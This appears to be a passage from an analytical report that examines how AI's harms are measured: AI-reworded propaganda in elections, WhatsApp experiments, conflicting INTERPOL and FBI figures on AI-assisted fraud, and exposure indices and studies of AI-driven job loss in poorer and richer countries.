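Language models matter most for distortion. The researchers describe "AIPasta", in which an operation uses a chatbot to reword one message many times so that it seems to come from different people. One Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice when accounts post identical captions, and that ChatGPT varies the wording. Indian operations still paid people to do the posting, since labour there is cheap. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's Simplified characters into Traditional ones used to expose foreign accounts. AI removes many of these mistakes, which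 weakens the sort of clue that OpenAI's investigators used to place accounts in mainland China.

No count from Bangladesh, Nepal or Brazil includes a category for AIPasta. Each post is too ordinary to attract a fact-check, and the campaign becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of posts. The chance that a campaign is recorded is therefore close to zero in most countries. Language models may well have played a larger role in these elections than the counts suggest, and nobody knows in which country that role was largest.

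The interviews have their own bias because the researchers found participants through experts and then through other participants, and recorded the conversations. A consultant who secretly makes deceptive videos has little reason to agree to a recorded interview, so the study may make Indian campaigns look more careful than they were. The 72 interviews also can't show how often each type of content appeared. They are better at showing which types exist, and therefore which types the other studies should have counted.

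### Effects on voters

Samples of messages help estimate E, and fact-checks supply N. Neither measures h, which here is the chance that a fake changes what somebody believes or does.

Islam and Abrar note that users commenting on the Bangladeshi videos thanked the AI characters as if they were real. This suggests that some people were fooled, but people who comment warmly on a party's video probably already supported the party. The Nepal researchers say they did not examine whether misinformation affected votes.

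The best evidence from outside rich countries comes from experiments on WhatsApp. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues paid some users before Brazil's 2022 election to turn off automatic downloads of images, audio and video for three weeks and to avoid opening any. They then showed participants four true and four false headlines. Those who had avoided media had already seen fewer of the headlines, especially the false ones. But they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their feelings towards the other side's voters had hardly changed.

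Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, describe a larger version during the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. It enrolled 2,426 people, of whom 2,220 finished. Some avoided media on WhatsApp for four weeks and others limited their daily time on it. The main results were similar. According to the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil arguments but kept up less with political news, and their political attitudes did not shift. They also reported feeling better.

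These experiments did not test AI content separately. If only about 1% of the content on Indian WhatsApp was AI-made in 2024, participants avoided very few AI fakes, and the results can't show what effect those fakes would have had. The results still make large effects from AI less likely, because taking away a month of images and video, including all the ordinary misinformation, did not change attitudes. The small AI portion would have to be far more persuasive than the rest to matter much.

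There are three reasons not to conclude more than that. People may have formed their views over years, in which case a month without WhatsApp would change little even if the app had shaped those views. Participants' friends and relatives were still using WhatsApp and could pass on what they had seen. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group would also probably miss a shift of one or two percentage points in how people voted.

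Persuasion may also be the wrong effect to test for. *Generative Propaganda* cites an experiment in which people were more likely to see a genuine consensus in AIPasta, where AI rewords one message many times, than in the same message copied word for word. The WhatsApp studies measured people's own attitudes, not how popular they thought each side was, so they could have missed this effect.

Garimella now doubts that misinformation on WhatsApp has the effects commonly assumed, according to the summary of an interview, Garimella (2026), *Misinformation on WhatsApp*. The summary also raises the question of what else might be driving the harms that first drew him to the subject.

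A shift in votes too small for an experiment to detect can still decide a close seat. Dismislab found that 22 Bangladeshi constituencies had margins of fewer than 5,000 votes. The BNP won 209 of the 300 seats, and it and its allies took nine of the 22 close ones. If all nine had gone the other way, the BNP would still have had at least 200 seats. Misinformation with small effects, whether or not AI made it, could therefore have changed the result in some of these constituencies without changing which party governs Bangladesh.

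## Fraud: why police figures differ so widely between regions

Police figures ought to be a better guide to fraud than news reports, because fraud usually involves a payment and some victims go to the police, but figures for 2025 on AI's share of online crime differ widely between Africa and the United States. According to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), 55% of cybercrime cases in Africa involved AI. In the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where anyone can report online crime. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

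Taken at face value, police figures show AI to be 25 times as common in African cybercrime as in American cybercrime. Both figures include crimes other than fraud, such as hacking and extortion, and neither separates the use of language models from the use of cloned voices and fake videos.

### Where INTERPOL's 55% comes from

INTERPOL sent a survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 answered. It describes the 55% as the sum of 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". These words fit how often a police agency comes across AI better than they fit a share of cases, because a single fraud can't involve AI occasionally. A chart in the report sorts each region's answers into frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure, which look like options an agency would choose to describe its whole caseload.

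The arithmetic fits this reading. If each country gave one answer, 17 of 36 would be 47% and 3 of 36 would be 8%. Together they make 20 of 36, or 56% after rounding, so somebody probably got 55% by adding the rounded figures. The arithmetic is weak evidence on its own, since more than a third of whole-number percentages match some number of thirty-sixths after rounding. The wording of the options is much stronger evidence.

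The 55% is therefore very probably the share of responding countries whose police said they saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. This is an inference, because INTERPOL doesn't describe the figure this way.

The share of cases could be far lower. If the three agencies that see AI frequently found it in 30% of their cases, the 17 that see it occasionally found it in 5%, and the other 16 found it in 1%, the average would be about 5%, but the survey would still produce 55%. An unweighted survey also counts a country with a few hundred thousand people as much as Nigeria. The response rate was 94% in West Africa and 56% in East Africa, so the result represents some regions better than others.

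The FBI receives about 61 complaints a day that mention AI. If INTERPOL had asked it the same question, it would surely have answered at least "occasionally", and the American figure by INTERPOL's method would be 100%.

INTERPOL seems to have made a similar slip about Asia. In announcing an assessment based on 18 countries in Asia and the South Pacific, INTERPOL (2026) reported that cybercrime made up 30% of recorded crime in more than half of the countries surveyed. But in the line under the headline, it wrote that cybercrime accounted for over 30% of all recorded crime across the region. That doesn't follow, because the remaining countries could have much lower shares and much more crime.

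### Where the FBI's 2.2% comes from

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the label mostly depends on what victims write. It can therefore be missing from frauds that involved AI and applied to some that didn't.

Many victims of AI-assisted fraud never learn that AI was involved. The table shows how often complaints about different crimes mentioned it in 2025.

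| Type of crime | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Fake jobs | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the crimes that depend most on written messages. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate the email account of a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or card details. Language models are well suited to writing both kinds of message, yet victims of these crimes mention AI least often, as we would expect if people recognise AI-written text less often than deepfakes. The FBI's figure is therefore probably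 least complete for language models.

Complaints can also mention AI when the criminals used none. INTERPOL describes African scams that sold investors access to fake AI trading platforms. A victim of such a scam in Ohio would naturally mention AI in a complaint, and the FBI would label it "AI Related" even if the platform was only a website showing invented profits. Some of the 4,356 investment complaints are probably of this kind, which matters for the total because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million.

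The FBI thinks the undercount is the bigger problem. It contrasts the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment losses and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Age may also affect who notices. People over 60 mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, though scammers may use different methods on older people.

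The FBI's list of crime types covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI and 768,452 of all complaints. The shares in the table could change if the FBI classified the rest.

The same true share of AI crime could produce both the American and African figures. If AI played a part in 55% of American cybercrime and one in 25 of those victims noticed and mentioned it, the FBI would have recorded 2.2%. If instead a quarter of victims mention AI when criminals use it, and 1% mention it when criminals don't, a recorded share of 2.2% would imply a true share of about 5%. Nobody has measured either rate, so the FBI's data can't show whether the true share is 5% or 55%.

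### How $484 million became the cost of AI crime

INTERPOL reported that Africa's losses to cybercrime rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and that the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. These figures came from INTERPOL's own police operations.

In September and October 2024, INTERPOL and the African Union's police body ran Operation Serengeti, in which 19 African countries arrested 1,006 suspects. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) linked the cases to nearly $193 million in losses "worldwide". A second operation, Serengeti 2.0, ran from June to August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* reported totals of 87,858 victims and $484,965,199 in losses.

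The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025), a report on a research project that helped with both operations, printed the two sets of totals side by side and labelled them correctly. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) cited that report but described the figures as the total value of cybercrime. In June 2026, INTERPOL cited Microsoft for the losses across Africa, presenting the results of its own operations as totals for the continent.

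The rise from $192 million to $484 million therefore comes from comparing two sets of police cases. According to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025), a single investment fraud that Zambian police uncovered had 65,000 victims and cost them an estimated $300 million. That is 62% of the losses and 74% of the victims in Serengeti 2.0. Without it, losses would have been about $185 million, slightly less than in 2024.

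INTERPOL linked more than $21 million in losses to Operation Sentinel, in October and November 2025, and $45 million to Operation Red Card 2.0, in December and January. The $484 million includes neither amount, so it is too low even as a total of the losses INTERPOL knew about.

INTERPOL's announcement of the Serengeti 2.0 results doesn't mention AI. The Zambian scammers advertised cryptocurrency investments and told victims to download several apps. Police in Côte d'Ivoire broke up an inheritance scam, which INTERPOL called one of the oldest frauds on the internet. Some of these criminals may well have used AI, but nobody published an estimate of how much money it helped them take.

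People who repeated the $484 million figure linked it to AI. Oluka (2025), in *MDDR*, put it in the same headline as a surge in AI-driven attacks in October 2025. In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa" and that AI-facilitated scams were among the main causes of the rise in losses. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* combined the two figures in its headline and gave the number of countries surveyed as 26 instead of 36. News Central's *Africa Loses $484 Million to AI-Driven Cybercrime* attributed all the losses to AI.

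The AIM, which classifies news articles with software, then recorded the survey as an AI incident. The entry, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*, attributes $484 million in losses to criminals' use of AI. The AIID's editors would probably have classified the survey as an issue instead, because it describes a general pattern. The entry adds one to the AIM's incident count, the same as a single fake video, but anyone who adds up the losses in AIM entries would include $484 million that nobody has traced to AI.

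News reports also misstated the American figure, though less severely. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reported that AI "accounts for" the 22,364 complaints, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. The FBI had confirmed only that the complaints mentioned AI. But its report gave a separate figure for AI, which journalists could quote instead of the $20.9 billion total. If AI's share of losses in Africa were the same as in the American complaints, it would be about $21 million of the $484 million. There is no particular reason to expect the shares to match, but the example shows how much the headlines about Africa could have overstated AI's role.

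### Losses per person and as a share of GDP

Whether Africans or Americans lose more to online crime, AI-assisted or not, depends on which total for African losses and which denominator the comparison uses.

The FBI's total includes almost $1.6 billion that people outside the United States reported losing, which leaves about $19.3 billion in losses for Americans. For Africa, the Serengeti 2.0 figure is $484 million, but INTERPOL also cites a much higher figure from the cybersecurity company Serianu, at least $5 billion in direct economic damage in 2025. The table uses approximate populations of 342 million for the United States and 1.5 billion for Africa, and approximate GDPs of $30 trillion and $3 trillion.

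| | United States | Africa (police operation) | Africa (damage estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $19.3 billion | $484 million | $5 billion |
| Losses per person | $56 | $0.32 | $3.33 |
| Share of GDP | 0.064% | 0.016% | 0.17% |

Based on the police operation's total, Americans lost about 175 times as much per person as Africans, but four times as much as a share of GDP, because GDP per person is about 44 times as high in the United States. Based on the damage estimate, Americans lost 17 times as much per person, but Africans lost 2.6 times as much as a share of GDP.

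None of these comparisons is fair, because the figures were collected in different ways. The $19.3 billion covers a year of complaints to a permanent website, the $484 million covers the cases in one operation, and the $5 billion is an estimate that may include unreported losses. Americans also fail to report many losses, so a comparable American estimate would be higher than $19.3 billion. The table is mainly useful as a warning against treating the 175-fold gap as a difference in harm.

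If losses were measured the same way everywhere, losses as a share of GDP would be the better guide to how badly fraud hurts people, since losing $300 is much worse for someone who earns $2,000 a year than for someone who earns far more. Losses per person are a better guide to where criminals make their money. Neither measure shows how many people are defrauded. INTERPOL reports that criminals in Kenya took an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets in 2025 by getting phone companies to issue more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards. That is about $31 per card, whereas the average complaint to the FBI involved a loss of $20,699. Measured in dollars, one average FBI complaint counts as much as about 670 of these Kenyan frauds.

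The FBI also accepts complaints from abroad, but the differences in complaint rates between countries probably reflect who thinks of reporting a crime to a foreign police force. In 2025 it received 7,479 complaints from Canada, 1,532 from South Africa and 1,219 from Nigeria, or about 180, 24 and 5 per million people, compared with up to 2,800 per million in the United States. A Nigerian whose scammer, bank and phone company are all in Nigeria has little reason to complain to the FBI. Greeks complained at about twice the British rate, but they are unlikely to be defrauded twice as often.

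### Scam centres

The losses in the table are also assigned to places in different ways. The FBI counts a loss where the victim lives, if the victim says where that is. The Serengeti totals count losses in cases that African police investigated, wherever the victims were. In the first operation, for example, Angolan police broke up an online casino that mostly targeted Brazilians and Nigerians. The 65,000 victims of the Zambian fraud lost an average of about $4,600 each, more than three times Zambia's GDP per person. INTERPOL doesn't say where they lived, but either they were unusually rich for Zambians or many of them lived elsewhere.

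Scam centres make the problem worse because they harm people in several countries. These are compounds or offices where organised groups run online fraud. According to the FBI, cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, over a third of all the losses reported to it. Criminal groups based in Southeast Asia carried out most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Counting the losses by the offenders' location would move most of them from the United States to Southeast Asia.

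The forced workers don't appear in the FBI's losses. INTERPOL reported that in Cameroon in 2024, a group lured people from seven countries with promises of jobs or training, charged them a fee, and held them captive until they had drawn in others. In Zambia, police who found a scam centre in 2025 disrupted a suspected trafficking network and confiscated 372 forged passports, also from seven countries. Someone from a neighbouring country who answers a fake job advertisement and ends up defrauding Europeans is a victim in one country and an offender in another, but a count of money lost would record only the Europeans' losses.

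Exposure for the forced workers is the number of job seekers who see the advertisements, not the number of people the scammers can reach. Language models could have opposite effects on fraud victims and forced workers. The FBI says investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to the victim. If one worker could handle ten times as many victims, fraud losses might rise while traffickers needed fewer people. But more profitable fraud might also attract more traffickers. The police figures can't show which has happened.

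INTERPOL says 26 of the 36 African countries it surveyed (72%) reported scam centres. Of all respondents, 8% said the centres were "extremely" present, 17% "very", 33% "moderately" and 14% "slightly". Another 17% said there were none, and 11% had no information. Leaving out "slightly" reduces the 72% to 58%. Police in Zambia have raided a centre, so they have good evidence that centres are present. Police elsewhere may be guessing, and an agency that has never looked for scam centres could honestly report that there are none.

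This makes it hard to compare Africa with Southeast Asia. The African figure is the number of governments that think they have the problem, while the FBI's figure is the amount of money Americans lost to it, and neither measures the number of centres or workers. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that such centres operate in several African countries as well as in Southeast Asia.

Adding up regional losses to get a global figure can count the same business email compromise twice. INTERPOL cites Microsoft's finding that one group of offenders in South Africa mainly targets companies in the United States. If an American company complained to the FBI and South African police investigated the same theft, the money could appear in both countries' losses.

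### Security companies' data

INTERPOL says it checked its survey against data from security companies to remove reporting bias. Security software can detect attacks that no victim notices or reports. But a company sees only attacks on its own customers or on the parts of the internet it monitors, and its customers aren't spread evenly across regions.

Counts of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can be a poor guide to risk. The security company TrendAI recorded 92% of its African detections in South Africa, 16,997 in Cabo Verde and 5,822 in Nigeria. Cabo Verde has about half a million people and Nigeria has well over 200 million, so the rate per person was more than a thousand times as high in Cabo Verde. It is hard to believe that the risk differs that much. TrendAI may have few customers in Nigeria, or one infected network in Cabo Verde may have set off thousands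 of alerts. INTERPOL doesn't give the number of protected computers in each country, so readers can't calculate even a rough rate of detections per computer.

The data on AI are weaker still. INTERPOL discusses sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures, under a heading about AI-powered attacks. It cites 600,000 TrendAI detections in Africa, 30% of them from South Africa and 13% from Kenya. Most were mass emails from a botnet, a network of infected computers. The senders of such emails don't need to have any pictures, so the detections aren't evidence of deepfakes. The percentages also appear to show where the emails came from, which may be where the infected computers were. The victims and criminals could have been elsewhere.

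INTERPOL also reports that deepfake incidents in Africa increased sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The figure comes from Smile ID, which checks people's identities for African businesses. If most of these incidents are attempts to fool such checks, the count would grow whenever Smile ID gained customers or improved its detection software, even if the number of attempts stayed the same. The incidents would also be a different crime from the fake investment videos that dominate news reports. In these cases, the bank or phone company may be the first to lose money.

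For Asia, INTERPOL reports that discussions of deepfakes rose by 600% between February and June 2024 on criminal forums and Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian offenders. This is also a sevenfold increase, but in messages, which might be advertisements for face-swapping software, questions about whether it works, or complaints from buyers. INTERPOL's announcement doesn't give the starting number, and a rise from ten to 70 would mean much less than a rise from 10,000 to 70,000. The figure is reasonable evidence that criminals were becoming interested in deepfakes, but it doesn't measure how many people they deceived, and a channel's members can live anywhere.

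Forum discussions could still give early warning of fraud. Criminals have to find tools before they use them, so discussion might rise months before victims complain. Researchers could test this by checking whether past rises in discussion preceded rises in police reports from the same region, but only where police have recorded AI fraud consistently.

Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to emphasise new ones. INTERPOL sometimes repeats their emphasis. In its chapter on AI, it presents PromptLock, ransomware that uses generative AI to write its own code, as an "emerging strain". A few pages later it acknowledges that academics created PromptLock as a concept and that criminals have not yet used such technology at scale.

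### Whether police can recognise AI

The 36 agencies that answered INTERPOL's survey had to judge whether AI was involved in their cases, and many were poorly placed to do so. INTERPOL says most frontline officers and investigators in Africa have no training in recognising AI-generated content. It reports that 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats and 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise. These figures also equal 8 and 3 out of 36, so they may again be shares of countries rather than of units or analysts. Insufficient digital forensics tools were a problem for 94% of agencies, and many cybercrime units have fewer than ten people.

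An officer without training or tools could mistake ordinary fraud for AI fraud, or the reverse. A phishing email in perfect French might look like the work of a language model even if a fluent speaker wrote it. Phone calls that use a cloned voice are usually not recorded, so the officer has only the victim's memory to go on. The survey let agencies answer "Not sure", but those that gave a definite answer might still have been wrong.

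American police aren't necessarily better at recognising AI-enabled fraud. The FBI's label depends on the victim, so its analysts don't have to establish that AI was used. The other agency relies on police to recognise AI, but neither victims nor police can do so reliably. A survey that asked victims in both regions the same questions would at least remove the difference in who makes that judgement.

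Legal definitions can also keep AI crimes out of police figures. INTERPOL notes that some African countries don't include the creation of deepfakes in their definition of cybercrime. Police there may record a deepfake scam as ordinary fraud or not at all, so the absence of such scams from the cybercrime figures would not show that they are rare.

INTERPOL recommends training investigators to identify synthetic voices, forged identities and automated phishing. This would probably help them solve cases, but it would also raise the number of recorded cases even if crime itself did not change, as the AIID's searches did in the Balkans. Countries that trained their police first would then appear to have more AI crime than their neighbours.

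## Job loss: predicted exposure and observed effects by country

Unlike a fraudulent payment, a lost job often has no date, because a firm can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 staff, a third of whom leave each year, and its manager installs a chatbot and stops replacing them. After a year about 670 people work there, and the 330 or so people the firm would otherwise have hired don't know they missed out on a job.

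The cause of a layoff is open to dispute because managers may not give the real reason. A manager whose firm has lost a big client may tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient, while one who has replaced workers with a chatbot may call it restructuring.

Incident databases can still include forecasts of job losses. In December 2025, the UN Development Programme warned that AI could eliminate jobs and widen inequality, particularly in Asia and the Pacific. The AIM's software grouped more than 30 articles about the warning into one entry, OECD's *UNDP Warns AI May Widen Global Inequality*, and labelled it a hazard because the harms had not yet happened. The software was inconsistent, labelling an article on the UN's news site a hazard and an article with the same headline on another site "complementary information".

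Economists also predict which jobs AI could affect, and look for changes in hiring and employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most of their figures cover generative AI as a whole and rarely separate text from images, though language models account for most of the office work involved.

### Building an exposure index

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist. It is not the exposure term E in N = E × h × p, and it doesn't measure job losses.

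The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, built a widely used index together with a Polish research institute. *Generative AI and jobs*, the 2025 paper that introduced the current version, describes most of the process:

1. The researchers took the 29,753 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations and drew a representative sample of 2,861.
2. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate these tasks, collected 52,558 ratings, and compared them with the views of a smaller group of international experts.
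3. With help from AI models, they used the results to score the tasks of 436 internationally defined occupations.
4. They calculated each occupation's average score and how much its tasks differed from one another. This gave six categories, from "not exposed" up to "gradient 4", where nearly all the tasks score high.
5. For each country, they added up the share of workers whose occupations fall in the four exposed gradients.

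The fourth step matters because two jobs with the same average exposure can have very different prospects. If AI could do half the work of every task in one job, but all the work of half the tasks in another, the second worker would still have tasks that AI couldn't do. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, cite American research by Hampole and colleagues that fits this idea. Demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but it rose when exposure varied more between tasks.

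Only the last step uses information about the country. A secretary gets the same score in Warsaw and Lilongwe, so two countries' figures can differ only if their mix of jobs differs.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares six versions of the main indices and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because most of the indices rely on similar descriptions of tasks and similar judgements about what AI can do. The correlations also show only that the indices rank occupations in much the same order. Two indices could rank every job identically and still give very different national figures if one used a lower threshold for counting a job as exposed.

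### Estimates by income and sex

| Estimate of exposed jobs | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| ILO model, 2025 | 34% | 11% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, average of national surveys, 2026 | 32% | 15% |
| ILO news release, March 2026 | 41% | 11% |
| IMF, 2024 | 60% (advanced economies) | 26% |

The ILO's 2025 model estimated that 25% of jobs in upper-middle-income countries and 20% in lower-middle-income countries are exposed. The 41% figure for high-income countries may cover only women's jobs, because it comes from a paragraph on women's employment in an ILO announcement about women's work. If it covers all jobs, the ILO's estimate for high-income countries rose by a fifth in a year while its estimate for low-income countries stayed the same.

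The IMF's 2024 estimates, by Cazzaniga and colleagues, are much higher than the ILO's at every income level, with 40% for emerging economies. The IMF estimates are based on an American index that covers AI in general, including image recognition. The IMF and the ILO agree on which countries have more exposed jobs, but not on how many jobs are exposed.

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives more useful figures by separating the jobs that AI might replace from those it might help with. Generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in all other countries. The share of jobs in which it could make workers meaningfully more productive differs much less, at 18.7% and 16.2%. The two shares for high-income countries add up to 32.9%, close to the ILO's 34%, but this isn't independent confirmation because the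 World Bank's report uses the ILO's index.

The ILO found that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analysed. In the 2025 index, occupations in the highest-risk category made up 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide and 2.4% of men's, according to UN News (2025). In high-income countries, the shares were 9.6% and 3.5%. Women hold most clerical jobs, such as payroll clerk and receptionist, whose tasks software can easily copy.

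The ILO lists Switzerland, the UK and the Philippines among the places where more than 40% of women's employment is exposed. The Philippines is far poorer than the other two, but it has a large industry that handles calls and paperwork for foreign companies, so income alone is a poor predictor of its exposure.

### Why poorer countries score lower

Most people in poor countries farm, trade, build or make things by hand, and a language model can't do much of that work. The World Bank gives Ethiopia and Viet Nam as examples of countries whose workers are concentrated in the least exposed jobs.

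The true gap may be even wider than the scores imply. Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys of workers' skills in 46 countries to compare what people in the same occupation do. Workers in poorer countries did far fewer analytical tasks, which generative AI is best at, even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. An accountant in a small Ghanaian firm, for example, may spend more of the day on paper records and visits to the bank than a Polish accountant. The index assumes that their work is identical, so it would overstate the Ghanaian accountant's exposure.

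An exposure score covers both harm and benefit, so a low score isn't necessarily good news. Gmyrek and colleagues note that in poor countries, the people whose jobs AI could replace mostly work in offices with an internet connection, so firms could replace them fairly quickly. Many of the people AI could help, however, lack an adequate connection. In earlier work on Latin America, two of the same researchers and their colleagues found that poor access to digital technology held back almost half of the jobs that could benefit.

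The World Bank found that internet users in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, while the gap in exposure was only about threefold. Differences in the kinds of jobs people do therefore cannot explain most of the gap in use. An IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), estimates that the time AI saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, and finds that in developing economies the value goes mostly to a small group of professionals.

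The few exposed jobs in a poor country can also matter disproportionately. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of growth, according to the World Bank. Gmyrek and colleagues add that office work helped many people, especially women, move into secure employment in countries that are now rich. If firms in Kenya automate this work before it expands, people will lose opportunities that cannot appear in job-loss statistics, because the jobs will never have existed.

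### Job advertisements

The broadest study of observed effects is by Huang and colleagues, whose results appear in the *World Development Report*. It uses online job advertisements from 84 economies, half of them high-income, between 2021 and 2025, and compares advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace with other advertisements, before and after ChatGPT's release. In high-income countries, advertisements for the replaceable jobs fell strongly relative to the others. In the other countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

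A result near zero can mean that there was no effect or that the data are too sparse to detect one. Few employers in low-income countries advertise jobs online, and those that do are probably larger and more modern than most. The World Bank says the data aren't fully representative of poorer countries.

The evidence for South Asia is more detailed, but it includes two very different figures. The World Bank (2025) reported in October that job listings had fallen by around 20%, relative to other occupations, in the occupations most exposed to AI and easiest to replace with it. The *World Development Report* attributes a 1.6% reduction in job postings to the introduction of generative AI.

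Both figures are plausible because they measure different things. The 20% describes a small group of office jobs, while the 1.6% comes from a sample of 196,202 firms and measures the effect of moving from a fairly unexposed job to a fairly exposed one. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* points out that most South Asian jobs are manual and have little exposure. A newspaper could report either number as AI's effect on Indian hiring, although one is about 12 times the other.

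A relative fall of 20% can also occur without any drop in advertisements for exposed jobs. If those listings stayed level while others rose by 25%, the relative fall would be exactly 20%. The comparison is valid only if listings for both groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, which is doubtful for 2022. Technology companies, which employ many of the most exposed workers, had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back.

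Subsidiaries of multinationals in South Asia cut hiring more than local firms did. This makes AI a more likely explanation, because a general slump in office hiring would probably have hit local firms too. But multinationals depend more on American and European demand, which could have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

In China, a study of online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 also found losses, mostly in entry-level, highly paid and graduate jobs, and in larger, richer cities. National averages would hide much of this variation.

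### Call centres and business services

AI's effects on poorer countries should appear first in business process outsourcing, in which companies pay outside firms to handle work such as customer calls, payroll and data entry. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes how multinationals moved this routine work to countries such as the Philippines and India, and argues that generative AI could reverse the move. The industry employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In India, outsourcing and information technology together employ over 4 million.

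In a presentation, the World Bank (2026) reported that outsourcing firms in South Asia had adopted AI quickly, that their exports had surged, and that younger workers with upper-middling skills had lost jobs. This looks more like Indian firms using AI themselves and winning more business while hiring fewer people. If American banks had instead replaced Indian call centres with their own chatbots, India's service exports should have fallen.

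The Philippines has a similar industry, but the evidence of job loss there is weaker. Its high exposure scores show that many jobs are at risk, and the World Bank's report opens its chapter on jobs with an imagined Filipino call-centre worker who wonders how long customers will prefer to speak to a person. Neither establishes that anyone there has lost a job. The South Asian result also shouldn't be applied directly to the Philippines, because voice calls make up a different share of the work in each country and may be harder to automate than written chats.

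Other studies of offshoring disagree on even the direction of AI's effect. The *World Development Report* cites one that found AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries, one that found no measurable effect, and one that found a large fall on a freelancing platform.

### Freelancers

*Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) is the study that found a large fall. It uses records from an online marketplace where clients, many of them in the United States, Australia and the UK, hire freelancers in over 100 countries. About 91% of the transactions cross a border. The data cover more than 2,700 skills, from proofreading to soldering, between January 2022 and December 2024.

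One study measured exposure by asking a GPT model how well generative AI could do the tasks behind each skill, averaging its answers over 100 repetitions. It then tested whether contracts fell more for exposed skills after ChatGPT came out. For a skill of average exposure, the number of contracts to developing countries fell by 34% and the number of active workers by 35%. The study found no effect on workers in developed countries.

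The paper gives two figures for the fall in the value of contracts, 43% and 53%. The first is probably right. Multiplying the estimated coefficient, −0.82, by the average exposure, 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, gives −0.53. This is a change in the logarithm of contract value and corresponds to a fall of about 41%, so the 53% appears to be the same result without the conversion to a percentage change.

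Some of the exposure scores are odd. The model rated COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use, as harder to automate than genealogy or anthropology. Betai and Chen suggest that AI is worse at obsolete technologies, but the model may have given low scores to anything old, since Google Buzz and MySpace are also near the bottom. The estimated effect is probably too small, because such errors make exposed and unexposed skills harder to tell apart.

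Freelancers who stayed on the platform had 37% fewer contracts each, but their average contract was worth 41% more. This implies that their earnings fell by about 11%, which wasn't statistically significant. The top 1% of workers increased their share of the work by 17 to 20 percentage points. The overall loss therefore fell mainly on people who stopped getting contracts, and the platform's records don't show whether they found other work.

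Gmyrek and colleagues report that earlier research on freelancing found similar changes. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that advertisements for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for writers and translators collapsed, while demand for some skills that complement AI grew. Because clients can stop hiring a freelancer overnight without paying severance, freelancing is a good early signal but a poor guide to the size of the effect on ordinary employees.

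### Payrolls and registers

Rich countries have records of who is employed. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13% relative to employment among young people in less exposed ones. Gmyrek and colleagues, who summarise the study, note that the result holds after allowing for conditions at each firm, so firms cutting their whole workforce after losing customers wouldn't explain the gap. Wages hardly changed, so the adjustment came through the number of jobs.

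In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records on pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects of more than about 1%.

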